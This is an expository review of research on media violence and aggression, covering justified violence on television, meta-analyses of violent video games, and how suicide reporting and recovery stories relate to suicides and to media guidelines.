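| The winner was taking revenge for an earlier beating | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| The loser wanted revenge and got it later in the film | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| The loser wanted revenge and failed | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Both men were professionals without a grudge | 5.2 | 6.8 |

The angry men gave stronger shocks after watching successful revenge than after watching failed revenge, even when the avenger was badly beaten first. The groups did not differ in how violent or exciting they found the film, so the difference came from how the men understood the fight.

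The men who were not angry, by contrast, gave their strongest shocks after the fight between professionals, and that average was the highest in the table. Geen and Stonner suggest that these men had no grudge and were only doing what the experimenter asked, so they were more like boxers who were just doing a job. If so, viewers compare their own reasons with the character's, and a motive that weakens one person's restraint may not affect another's. Each group had only about ten men, so I would not rely on any single number, but an earlier experiment by the same two researchers had found the same reversal.

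Hoyt's 1970 experiment also counts against a purely moral interpretation, because angry volunteers were more aggressive after watching a beating described as revenge than after watching the same beating described as self-defence.

*Reactions of Juvenile Delinquents to “Justified” and “Less Justified” Movie Violence* (1974) describes a similar test on young offenders in an institution, who might care less about such stories than students do. Among those whom the accomplice had insulted, the ones who saw a callous exploiter beaten gave stronger shocks than those who saw no film, but only somewhat stronger shocks than those who saw a more sympathetic man beaten.

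A violent film can look harmful merely by contrast with a calming one, so a comparison group that sees no film is important. In *Where is the facilitation of media violence*, Donnerstein, Donnerstein and Barrett found that among people who were angry before the film began, neutral films reduced aggression, while violent films left it about the same as no film. Geen and Stonner had no group without a film, so their results can't show whether successful revenge raised aggression or failed revenge lowered it.

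In earlier experiments, the justified attacker was usually also the more likeable one. Lachlan (2003), in *Media Exposure's Impact on Latitude of Moral Sanction for Violent Reprisal*, argues that those experiments therefore couldn't separate the effect of a good motive from the effect of a likeable character. In Lachlan's study, 225 students each watched one of nine versions of a violent clip, in which the attacker was liked, disliked or neutral and his motive was acceptable, unacceptable or unknown. Violence by liked characters could encourage hostile responses whatever the motive, and liked characters with bad motives seemed especially likely to shift attitudes in favour of aggression. Students were also surprisingly approving of violence by a neutral attacker whose motive was unknown. These results mostly concern how much retaliation students found acceptable, not whether they would hurt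 anyone themselves.

*Intersubject Synchronization of Late Adolescent Brain Responses to Violent Movies* (Adebimpe, Bassett and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of 26 young fans of violent films, taken while they watched gun violence with the blood and suffering edited out. Activity rose and fell together across viewers in a region associated with reward during justified violence, and in a region that responds to unpleasant events during unjustified violence. The researchers infer that such viewers find justified violence acceptable, but this study, too, did not test whether anyone imitated it.

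Lachlan's distinction changes how to read the television counts. In Hwang's data, 64% of the violence by purely good characters was justified, compared with 5% of the violence by purely bad ones. Broadcasters thus often pair good characters with justified violence, much as the early experimenters did. But the remaining 36% comes to about 1,700 unjustified acts by good characters in one year's sample. Those acts are relatively safe if motive is what matters, but they are among the riskiest portrayals on television if liking the character matters more.

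### When the punishment comes

Many television villains get caught, but often long after the violence. Just over a third of violent programmes had bad characters who were never punished, whereas 71% of violent scenes showed no immediate disapproval.

An adult can connect an arrest in the last five minutes of a programme with a beating in the first ten. A child has to remember the beating, follow the story in between and recognise the arrest as its result. Wilson explains that children under seven attend mostly to what happens immediately and can't yet take later punishment into account. *Television Violence*, a Canadian government review, adds that preschoolers are likely to miss subtle information about motives and consequences. A story that condemns violence only at the end may therefore affect a four-year-old much like one that never condemns it.

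Young children can respond to punishment when they see it right after the violence, as they did in Bandura's 1965 experiment. Bandura did not vary the delay, though, so the argument about late punishment rests on how children understand stories. Researchers could test it directly by showing children younger and older than seven the same attack, punished either immediately or half an hour later, and then watching them play.

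The same reasoning led the researchers to worry about cartoons. They called a portrayal "high-risk" if an attractive character used justified violence that went unpunished, did the victim little visible harm and seemed realistic to the viewer. Older children discount cartoons as unreal, but preschoolers have trouble telling fantasy from reality, so a cartoon could meet all five conditions for them. The researchers estimated that an American preschooler who watched mostly cartoons would see more than 500 such portrayals a year. That figure measures exposure, and it would take studies of children to learn how many of the portrayals they would imitate.

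## Violent media and aggression: meta-analyses and studies over time

Researchers have run hundreds of studies on whether violent media make people more aggressive. To combine them in a meta-analysis, they convert each study's result to a common scale, such as the correlation *r*, and take an average, usually giving larger studies more weight.

Haejung Paik and George Comstock's classic 1994 meta-analysis of television and film covered 217 studies and found an average correlation of 0.31 between watching violence and antisocial behaviour. That average combined results from experiments and surveys, and the behaviour ranged from mild aggression in a laboratory to crime. Paik and Comstock also worked before statisticians had developed most of today's corrections for unpublished results.

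Researchers then turned to video games. In 2010 Craig Anderson and colleagues combined 136 papers with about 130,000 participants. They found correlations of about 0.2 between violent games and aggressive behaviour in experiments, one-off surveys and longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. The psychologist Rowell Huesmann wrote that this ended doubts about the effects of violent games, but researchers were still arguing about those effects in 2026.

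### Experiments that never appeared in print

Journals prefer striking results, and researchers often don't write up experiments that found no effect, so the average effect in published experiments is too high. A sign of this publication bias is that small published experiments show bigger effects than large ones, because a small experiment reaches statistical significance only if its effect happens to be large.

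Anderson's team checked for publication bias with trim and fill, which adds imaginary studies to balance those that seem to be missing. They found little bias. Hilgard (2016), in *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, outlined a reanalysis of the same data with newer methods, which he published with Christopher Engelhardt and Jeff Rouder the following year. One method, meta-regression, fits a line relating the experiments' results to their precision, then extends it to estimate the result of an experiment with no sampling error. Another, the p-curve, uses only the statistically significant results. A real effect produces many results that pass the significance threshold easily and few that barely pass, so a flat curve suggests that the effect may not be real.

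The uncorrected average effect on aggressive behaviour in the experiments was an *r* of 0.21, and trim and fill lowered it only to 0.18. The p-curve estimate was 0.08, and the reanalysis as a whole put the effect between 0.02 and 0.15. An experiment needs about 140 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an *r* of 0.21, but about 960 for an *r* of 0.08. Four in five of the experiments that Anderson's team rated as best practice had fewer than 140.

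Those top-rated experiments had shown larger effects than the rest, which Anderson's team took as a sign that the effect is easier to see with better methods. Hilgard and his co-authors noticed that keeping only the top-rated experiments removed nearly all the non-significant results, so the larger effect might instead come from stronger selection for significant results.

Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied in *Violent Video Game Effects Remain a Societal Concern*. They accepted that selective publishing had damaged the evidence, but many of their corrected estimates were close to the original estimate, and they concluded that it was only modestly too high. Hilgard objected that several of their correction methods, including trim and fill, remove too little bias. The size of the remaining effect therefore depends on which correction one trusts.

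New experiments are a better way to settle this than further corrections to old ones. They can also address a second problem, which is that violent games are often more competitive or frustrating than the harmless games in the comparison group. Hilgard et al. (2019), in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, varied violence and difficulty separately and found that neither made players more aggressive. (The digit ratio compares the lengths of two fingers, and some researchers use it as a rough marker of testosterone before birth.)

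A single session may also be too short to matter. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) asked adults to play either the violent Grand Theft Auto V or the peaceful Sims 3 every day for two months, or to play no game. They found no significant change in aggression or empathy. But they had fewer than 100 participants, so by the arithmetic above they could easily have missed a small effect.

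The corrections weakened the survey findings much less. People who play more violent games tend to be more aggressive, but researchers disagree about why.

### Following the same young people

Longitudinal studies can narrow down the explanations. Researchers take children who were equally aggressive at the start and check whether those who played violent games more were more aggressive later.

Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression*, combined 24 longitudinal studies with over 17,000 participants, whose average ages ranged from 9 to 19. The time between measurements ranged from three months to four years. They counted only physical aggression because critics had complained that earlier work relied on aggressive thoughts and language. After controlling for earlier aggression, they found an effect of 0.106,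 which fell to 0.078 when they included all other available controls. The smaller figure means that a young person whose violent video game play was one standard deviation above average later scored 0.078 standard deviations higher on aggression. They found no sign of publication bias.

Three critics, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, repeated the analysis with newer studies in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (2020). They combined 28 samples totaling about 21,000 young people. Using the estimate with the most relevant controls from each study, they found an average effect of *r* = 0.059 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084) and no publication bias. Their preregistered plan, published before they ran the analysis, set 0.10 as the smallest effect they would call meaningful.

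Drummond and colleagues complained that Prescott's team had missed several studies and had sometimes used larger effects than the original papers reported, though they acknowledged that the team might have obtained extra analyses from the original researchers. Even so, the two teams' estimates, 0.078 and 0.059, are close, and their confidence intervals overlap. The teams mostly disagree about how to interpret an effect of that size.

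The critics' main argument concerns the quality of the studies. They gave each one a point for each of six good practices and found smaller effects in studies with higher scores. Three of the practices made a detectable difference on their own:

| Practice | Samples with it | Average *r* | Samples without it | Average *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised measure of aggression | 17 | 0.026 | 11 | 0.113 |
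| Measure of aggression validated in clinical settings | 5 | −0.005 | 23 | 0.070 |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games are | 12 | 0.028 | 16 | 0.079 |

With a standardised measure, researchers can't pick the questions or scoring that give the strongest result. The ten samples with at least three good practices had an average effect of 0.012, with an interval that includes zero. Studies that cited no contrary research had an average effect of 0.114, compared with 0.032 for the others, which suggests that researchers' expectations influenced some results. The number of control variables made no reliable difference, although critics have often blamed missing controls for the correlation.

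This is a serious argument, but the comparison of the ten best samples was exploratory, and good studies may differ from poor ones in other ways, such as the ethnicity of their participants. Prescott and colleagues found the largest effect among white participants and none among Hispanic ones, though only one of their two statistical models showed a reliable difference. Drummond and colleagues replied that most of the Latino participants were from Laredo, Texas, in studies with particularly good measures. There were only three Latino samples, with 750 people, which is too few to tell which explanation is right. With so few Latino samples, ethnicity can hardly account for the low average in the 17 samples with standardised measures.

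Expectations can bias sceptics too. Only two of the 28 samples came from preregistered studies, and Christopher Ferguson, one of the three critics, led both. Others have found similar results, which lessens this concern. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour*, fixed their methods in advance, classified games by official age ratings and asked carers about teenagers' aggression. They found no link, but they collected data at only one point in time, so they could not test for changes.

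Most of this research also relies on people's own reports of what they play. Johannes et al. (2022) instead used play records from game companies and found that time spent on two online shooting games had no measurable effect on aggressive feelings.

### What a correlation of 0.059 means

Squaring the correlation of 0.059 gives 0.0035, so differences in violent play statistically account for about 0.35% of the variation in later aggression. For Prescott's correlation of 0.078, the share is about 0.61%. Drummond and colleagues correctly point out that their share is 43% lower, but this makes the gap of 0.019 between the two correlations sound large.

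Among a million teenagers, half of them heavy players of violent games, with the same *r*, about 53% of the heavy players and 47% of the others would be in the more aggressive half. If the games caused the whole difference, nearly 30,000 teenagers would be in that half because of the games.

People who consider the effect meaningful rely on this kind of calculation, and they add that small effects may build up over years of play. Bushman, Anderson and colleagues also argue, in *Reply to Comments on SPSSI Research Summary on Media Violence*, that drawing conclusions from the full range of studies is less biased than picking out individual ones. Experiments and surveys have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is some evidence of a real effect. That evidence is weaker if the effect in each kind of study shrinks towards zero once researchers address its weaknesses.

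Critics reply that a correlation this small may not reflect the games at all. Participants may guess what the researchers expect, some teenagers give joke answers, and people who exaggerate on one questionnaire may exaggerate on the next. In a large enough sample, nearly everything correlates slightly with everything else. Drummond and colleagues say that restricting games on such evidence may make no more sense than restricting potatoes or eyeglasses.

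They set their threshold at 0.10 for this reason, but admit that the choice is debatable. One reviewer of their paper wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another wanted 0.2. The average correlation they found is above the first and below the second. No threshold can show whether the games caused the correlation, and the population calculation depends on the assumption that they did.

The critics also tested whether effects build up over time. Studies with a longer gap between measurements found slightly smaller effects, which the critics took as evidence against a build-up. Prescott's team had found some evidence of the opposite, but only in one of their two statistical models. Neither result is decisive, because a longer gap between questionnaires is not the same as more play, and it gives a child more time to change for other reasons.

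### Aggressive people may choose violent media

Aggressive teenagers may prefer violent games, which researchers call selection. Controlling for aggression at the start of a study partly corrects for this, but not for anything the first questionnaire did not measure, such as a violent home or a worsening temper.

Selection into violent viewing can begin before children start school. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (Pagani, Gilker Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,945 children born in Quebec in 1997 and 1998. A parent, nearly always the mother, reported how often the child watched very violent programmes at ages three and a half and four and a half. Children watched more of these programmes if they had seen physical aggression at home, if their parents had a history of antisocial behaviour, or if they were already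 aggressive at 18 months.

The children described their own behaviour about 11 years later, at age 15. After the researchers adjusted for those early differences and for others such as family income and the mother's education, boys who had watched more violence still reported slightly more physical aggression (0.074 on the same standardised scale as Prescott's figures), more aggression to get something they wanted (0.065) and more antisocial behaviour (0.076). Watching more violence was not reliably linked to hitting back when provoked among boys, or to any of the four measures among girls. The researchers didn't report testing whether the links differed between boys and girls, and on their figures the difference for physical aggression is borderline.

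The researchers describe 0.074 as a "7,4% unit increase", but it means 0.074 of a standard deviation. In the original units, each step up the exposure scale, for example from "rarely" to "sometimes", went with about a quarter of a point more on a physical-aggression scale from 0 to 32, on which boys averaged 3.5. The mother reported the viewing and the child reported the aggression, so one person's habits of answering can't explain the link. But the study measured exposure with a single question, and the researchers say they can't infer a cause.

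Other researchers use cross-lagged analysis to test both whether violent media use predicts later aggression and whether aggression predicts later violent media use, allowing for earlier levels of each. Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, surveyed pupils at a Chinese junior high school three times at six-month intervals, with a final sample of 259 pupils aged about 13 at the start. Violent media use at the first survey predicted aggression at the second (0.39), and violent media use at the second predicted aggression at the third (0.15). Aggression did not reliably predict violent media use between the first two surveys (0.13) but did between the last two (0.20). Dou and Zhang conclude that violent media use and aggression increase each other.

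The first of those figures is five times Prescott's average and looks too high. The unadjusted correlations between media violence at the first survey and the three kinds of aggression at the second were only 0.15 to 0.32, and controlling for earlier aggression would normally shrink them. The exposure score also multiplied how often pupils used media by how violent they liked it to be, so it partly measured a taste for violence, which is what selection is about. *Inconclusive longitudinal associations between violence exposure and adolescent conduct problems*, a 2026 comment on a study of exposure to violence more generally, warns that cross-lagged effects may be spurious.

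Dou and Zhang also say they have refuted the Catalyst Model, which holds that personality and domestic violence cause aggression and media violence does not. They base this on finding similar results for boys and girls, richer and poorer families, and urban and rural areas. None of those comparisons measures personality or violence at home, so they do not refute the model.

Newer methods separate between-person differences from within-person changes, which an ordinary cross-lagged analysis mixes together. Between-person differences show whether teenagers who generally play violent games are more aggressive than those who don't. Within-person changes show whether a teenager who plays them more than he usually does later becomes more aggressive than he usually is. If a stable trait makes some teenagers both more aggressive and more likely to choose violent games, the first pattern can appear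 without the second.

Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2024), in *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?*, followed Czech adolescents for two years with this method and found no significant effect on aggression. Teng and Bushman (2026), in *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects*, criticised the study for its measures, missing data and too complicated statistical model. When they reanalysed its public data, they found that players of violent games were considerably more aggressive than other teenagers, but that within the same person, more violent play was associated with less aggression. They also linked violent play to a later drop in cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel.

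Teng and Bushman argue that studies observe teenagers midway through their development, when the harm from earlier play already appears as a lasting difference between people. Lacko, Machackova and Smahel (2026), in *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research*, reply that, if so, older participants should show a different pattern from younger ones, which neither team found. They report that the drop in empathy disappears in a stricter version of the reanalysis. They also found errors in its exposure scores, such as a participant with games rated 2, 4 and 3 whose average was listed as 4 instead of 3. Some of their own results depend on how they score exposure, but none of the versions consistently showed harm.

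They also criticize the General Aggression Model more broadly. This theory holds that violent media first activate aggressive thoughts and, with repetition, build lasting ones. They argue that if its defenders can explain positive, null and negative results alike, no result could count against it. It is fair to ask for clearer predictions, but a study that begins at age 11 can't rule out harm done at age five. The Quebec study did begin early, and it found a link too small to explain a large difference between teenagers.

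In *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression*, Greitemeyer (2019) surveyed 980 American adults twice, six months apart. Participants' own playing of violent games did not reliably predict their later aggression, but their friends' playing did (0.09). Greitemeyer thinks aggression spreads from players to their friends. He found no sign that aggressive people gained friends who played more. However, participants described their friends themselves and may have assumed that aggressive friends play violent games.

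On social media, people may see violence because their friends post it. In Molenaar, Weerman and Defoe (2025), *An investigation of the relation between online and offline violence*, Dutch people aged 16 to 24 who saw more violent posts reported committing more violence themselves, as did those with friends who broke rules. This was a single survey of 292 people, so it can't show whether the posts encouraged violence or violent people had friends who posted fights.

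### The American Psychological Association's statements

The two camps also disagree about how divided the field is. Dartmouth's announcement of Prescott's results, *Children’s Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018), describes the sceptics as "a vocal minority", while Drummond and colleagues write that scholars have reached no consensus. Professional bodies have had to advise parents and politicians despite this dispute.

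In 2015 the American Psychological Association adopted a resolution based on a task force's review of research from 2009 to 2013. The task force linked violent games to more aggressive behaviour, thoughts and feelings and to less empathy, but found insufficient evidence of a link to delinquency or crime.

In 2013, before the review was finished, more than 200 scholars signed an open letter saying that the association's earlier statements went beyond the evidence. Researchers later had difficulty reproducing the task force's meta-analysis, which included studies that seemed to have no relevant data and left out many others that were available. Their own version showed a negligible relationship with aggressive behaviour, small ones with aggressive thoughts and feelings, and a stronger one with desensitisation (a weaker emotional reaction to violence).

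The association revised its resolution in 2020. It still said that violent video games were reliably but weakly associated with aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but it now warned against blaming violence on the games. It said that the evidence did not support a causal link and that blaming games distracts from better-established causes, such as a history of violence. The revision addressed only part of the criticism, and a few months later Drummond and colleagues called on the association to be more forthcoming about how small the long-term relationship is.

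Many studies do not clearly separate yelling and pushing from assault. The "physical aggression" scale in the Quebec study included gang fights and weapons, but also mocking people and saying hurtful things behind their backs, so a boy could score higher without hitting anyone. The study's antisocial scale comes closer to measuring crime, on which the task force lacked evidence. It covered arrests, convictions and being questioned by the police, but not whether the offence was violent. Boys averaged half a point out of ten on this scale, and each one-step increase on the preschool viewing scale was associated with a score 0.076 points higher.

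## Suicide reporting: harmful coverage, recovery stories and guidelines

Official statistics record suicides by date, age and sex. Researchers who study suicide reporting can therefore count deaths, while those who study violent games mostly rely on questionnaires about pushing and yelling. But nobody can randomly assign countries to read about a suicide, so nearly all the evidence on deaths compares the time before a story with the time after it. (People having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland.)

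### From Phillips to the 2020 meta-analysis

In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero dies by suicide, and people later blamed it for suicides across Europe. In 1897 the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation was too rare to change a country's suicide rate and that banning newspaper reports of suicides would be useless. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) credits the American sociologist David Phillips with the first evidence to the contrary. In 1974 Phillips found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* published stories about suicides, and he named this the Werther effect.

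Later studies disagreed. Steven Stack reviewed 55 of them and found an effect in only 36%. Of the 98 research articles in Domaradzki's more recent count, 69 found a harmful effect, 16 found no effect, 4 found a protective effect and 9 had mixed results. Sisask and Värnik (2012) also found an association in most of the 56 articles they reviewed in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, but warned of reporting bias. Publication bias and small samples make tallies like these hard to interpret.

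*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) estimated that suicides in the population rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%; 14 studies). When the media reported the method, suicides by the same method rose by 30% (18% to 44%; 11 studies). The studies typically tracked deaths for four weeks. Total suicides rose by 17% after the suicides of entertainers and by 8% after those of other celebrities, such as politicians.

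The rise in total suicides suggests that coverage does more than influence which method people choose, since a change of method alone would leave the total the same. Niederkrotenthaler and his co-authors propose that vulnerable people identify with the celebrity, or come to see suicide as an acceptable way to cope. Reporting a method may also remind people of one they already knew, so the effect isn't necessarily acquisition in Bandura's sense.

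The 13% is probably somewhat too high. Studies with small, non-significant results seemed to be missing from the literature, and three of the 14 studies concerned the same man, the actor Robin Williams. Keeping only the best of those three lowered the estimate to 10%. The results also varied so much between studies that no single figure fits every celebrity. In absolute terms, an earlier meta-analysis had found 2.6 extra suicides per million people in the month after such reports, or about 130 in a country of 50 million. (Domaradzki gives this as 2.6 per 100,000, which is ten times too many.)

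The meta-analysis found no clear association between suicides and suicide reporting in general, most of which isn't about celebrities. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, with an interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise. The interval looks narrow because it is for a single article. If every article had the same proportional effect, the interval for 50 more articles would run from a 14% fall to a 49% rise. The estimate also came from only five studies, which mixed potentially harmful articles with potentially helpful ones.

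### What a before-and-after comparison can show

To find out whether suicides rose, researchers have to estimate how many would have occurred anyway. Phillips averaged the counts for the same month in the year before and the year after. Researchers now usually forecast the following months from many years of earlier data, using a statistical model that accounts for the seasonal pattern and long-term trend.

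Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018) did this for the United States in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*. They used monthly counts since 1999 to forecast 16,849 suicides for August to December 2014, the five months beginning with Williams's death. The actual number was 18,690, which is 1,841 or 10.9% more than forecast. The paper reports the increase as 9.85% because it divides the excess by the observed number instead of the forecast. Deaths by the method Williams had used rose by 32%, and deaths by all other methods rose by 3%.

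The estimated excess depends on the forecast. In August 2014 alone there were 4,003 suicides, which is 417 more than the newer model predicted (3,586) but only 257 more than Phillips's averaging would have predicted (3,746). The newer model predicted the same months of 2013 well, which is reassuring. But suicides stayed near the top of the forecast range throughout 2015. If imitation fades within weeks or months, part of the rise may have had another cause.

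Analysts found increases of about 10% in Canada and Australia too, but not in England and Wales. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) reports 2,051 suicides there over the same five months, about 5% more than the 1,949 forecast. The difference was not statistically significant, but this does not rule out an effect, because the forecasts were imprecise. The forecast range for October, for example, was 355 to 435, so even a 10% rise would have fallen inside it.

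If the effect really was smaller in Britain, one reason may be that Williams was less popular there. His film *Mrs. Doubtfire* earned $0.55 per person in the United Kingdom and $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British reporting may also have been more restrained, although other journalists criticised it strongly at the time. Pitman and colleagues mention better services for middle-aged men as another possible reason, and acknowledge that all of these explanations are speculative.

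Even if suicides clearly rise after news coverage of a suicide, the coverage may not be the cause. Something else may have happened in the same month, such as a jump in unemployment. The death of a beloved person might also cause despair regardless of how they died. National counts do not show whether the people who died had seen the coverage.

*The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) deals with the first two problems better than most studies. It used daily suicide counts in South Korea from 2005 to 2018 and allowed for weather, share prices, unemployment and other influences. Suicides did not rise in the ten days before 13 heavily reported celebrity suicides. They were 16.4% higher the day after and averaged 19% higher over the first ten days, with an average increase of 34% among people aged 10 to 29. Over 40 days the average increase was 14%, which suggests that the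 effect fades.

Ha and Yang also looked at ten celebrity deaths from illness or accidents, and found no rise in suicides afterwards. These deaths were publicized too, and one singer who died of illness had more than twice as many news articles as any of the entertainers who died by suicide. Grief and heavy coverage alone are therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

Evidence about individual exposure is scarcer. In one study that Domaradzki reviews, a particular form of self-harm rose by 17% in the week after a British television drama depicted it, and 20% of the patients said the programme had influenced their decision. These patients had seen the programme, though they may have been wrong about their own motives. The case also shows that fiction can have an effect, although Stack found that studies of real suicides were about four times as likely to report imitation as studies of fictional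 ones.

### Stories of people who came through

A story about surviving a suicidal crisis might help readers, just as a story about a suicide might harm them. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, named this possibility the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Papageno thinks he has lost the woman he loves and considers suicide, until three boys remind him that he has other options.

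The researchers analysed 497 articles published in 11 Austrian newspapers in the first half of 2005. For each article, they compared the suicide rate in the newspaper's main region during the week from publication with the rate two weeks earlier. They skipped the week in between because television might already have reported the story. Suicides tended to fall after articles about people who had considered suicide but found another way to cope. They tended to rise after repeated reports of the same death and after articles that spread myths about suicide.

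Suicides also tended to rise after articles built around expert opinion or statistics, although reporting guidelines had treated such articles as protective. One possible reason is that newspapers turn to experts and statistics when suicide is already in the news. The study can't separate the effect of an article from the circumstances that led a newspaper to publish it. Articles from the same region and week also share nearly the same change in suicides, so the 497 articles provide much less evidence than 497 independent observations would.

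In *Is the narrative the message?* (2022), Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues studied 6,367 articles available to readers in Toronto between 2011 and 2014. They classed 2,882 articles as potentially harmful because these described either a celebrity's suicide or another person's suicide and its method. Only 355 were classed as potentially protective, because they included content such as a message of hope or information about help and did not mention a suicide or an attempt. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides rose or levelled off following the potentially harmful articles, fell following the potentially protective ones and barely changed following the rest.

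The Papageno hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the categories are crude. The researchers had to reconstruct each story's message from an earlier study's checklist, so an article could count as protective just for listing a helpline. They also treated articles published in the same week as separate events, even though the same deaths followed all of them.

Another example is a song by the rapper Logic whose title was the phone number of an American suicide helpline. Calls to the helpline increased greatly, and suicides fell during the periods when people discussed the song most on social media. This evidence is also observational, but it at least concerns deaths.

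### Trials of recovery stories

Researchers can ethically randomize people to see a hopeful story. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) combines individual data from eight such trials with 2,350 participants. The control groups saw similar material unrelated to suicide. The main analysis covered the 569 participants in six trials who had some vulnerability to suicide and completed the follow-up. Those who saw a recovery story had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than the control group, by 0.22 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of the control group had more suicidal thoughts than the average person who saw a recovery story. There was no clear effect on willingness to seek help (0.14, interval −0.15 to 0.43).

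The team decided to focus on vulnerable people after it had registered its plan. The focus is sensible, but choosing it late makes a chance finding somewhat more likely.

*Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the few trials with teenagers. The researchers randomly assigned 299 people aged 14 to 19 in Vienna to watch one of two short videos. In one, a 17-year-old boy describes a suicidal crisis and how a teacher, friends and professionals helped him through it. In the other, the same boy talks about food and fitness. Participants then rated on a six-point scale how important various reasons for living were to them, and the researchers treated low ratings as a sign of suicidal thinking.

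Immediately after the recovery video, suicidal thinking was 0.09 points lower than in the control group (interval 0.03 to 0.15). This is roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, and the video accounted for about 3% of the variation that other factors didn't explain. Four weeks later the difference was still 0.09, but the estimate was less certain (interval 0.00 to 0.19). The paper says the effect did not last, but the results are too uncertain to show whether it did.

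The abstract reports an increase in seeking help that lasted four weeks, which is true of the recovery group compared with its own starting point. Compared with the control group, the increase was clear immediately afterwards (0.20 on a seven-point scale) but not four weeks later (0.15, interval −0.04 to 0.33).

Identifying with the boy seemed to explain part of the effect on suicidal thinking, and identifying with a character may also explain some of the harm from other stories. In a film experiment, *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015), suicidal tendencies rose among vulnerable viewers, particularly those who identified with a protagonist who died by suicide.

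Recovery stories may affect psychiatric patients differently depending on their diagnosis. Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, gave 172 patients either an interview with someone who had overcome a suicidal crisis or an unrelated article. A week later, patients with mood disorders such as depression who had read the interview had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts than those who had read the unrelated article (*d* = −0.15). Among the 73 patients with other diagnoses, those who read the interview had slightly more suicidal thoughts immediately afterwards (*d* = 0.19), although the paper is inconsistent about whether this was statistically significant. The interview also briefly lowered patients' mood. The groups were small, so the difference between diagnoses needs another test.

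Other formats have had similarly modest results. In *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025), posts about hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts, especially among people who had more of them at the start. *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* describes an Austrian trial of videos in which LGBTQ people talked about overcoming difficulties. Suicidal thoughts decreased slightly among transgender and nonbinary viewers.

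All of these trials measured thoughts or intentions, because suicide is too rare to measure in trials of this size. At a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about eight in a million participants would die by suicide in a month. Most people who think about suicide do not die by it. One survey estimated that 9.4 million American adults had seriously considered it in the previous year. A small fall in the average score may therefore mean that some lives are saved or none, depending on whose thoughts change. The trial with psychiatric patients excluded anyone at imminent risk of self-harm, the group in which an effect on deaths would matter most.

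### What the guidelines ask of journalists

The World Health Organization published its first guidelines for reporting suicide in 2000. The 2023 edition, written with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, has 14 recommendations. Journalists who follow them can still cover suicide but present it differently, much as recontextualizing harmful text for language models changes the presentation without removing the subject.

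*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 studies from 11 countries on what happened after guidelines came out. The last column below is the share of articles that followed each rule after the guidelines divided by the share that followed it before, so a number above 1 is an improvement.

| What journalists should do | Main reason | Change in compliance (95% interval) |
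|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | Readers in crisis can use it immediately | 3.48 (0.92–13.10) |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | Myths can discourage people from seeking help | 1.56 (1.30–1.88) |
| Tell stories of coping and seeking help | They may reduce suicidal thoughts | 2.04 (0.83–5.03) |
| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | Many readers admire or identify with celebrities | 1.79 (0.82–3.91) |
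| Take care when interviewing bereaved people or those who have been suicidal | They may be at risk themselves | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) |
| Recognise that the story may affect journalists | Reporters can be vulnerable too | Not studied |
| Avoid making suicide the top story or repeating it unduly | Suicides rise more after prominent, repeated coverage | 0.98 (0.78–1.12) |
| Leave out the method | Suicides by the same method may rise | 1.33 (1.15–1.53) |
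| Leave out the location | It may draw others to the same place | 1.12 (0.90–1.38) |
| Avoid romanticising or normalising suicide, or presenting it as a solution | Readers may come to see it as an acceptable way to cope | 1.12 (0.98–1.29) |
| Avoid blaming a single cause | Readers with the same problem may think suicide is its natural result | 1.16 (1.02–1.33) |
| Avoid sensational headlines | Many people see only the headline | 1.06 (0.99–1.13) |
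| Leave out photographs, recordings and social media links | They can make the death more vivid | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |
| Leave out the details of a suicide note | It may encourage readers to identify with the decision to die | 0.96 (0.93–1.00) |

Studies of actual deaths support the guidelines' advice on celebrities, methods and repetition, while the advice on headlines, photographs and suicide notes depends more on plausible reasoning. Journalists clearly improved at following three rules, those on accurate facts, methods and single causes. The largest estimate in the table is for information about help, but it is too uncertain to count as a clear improvement.

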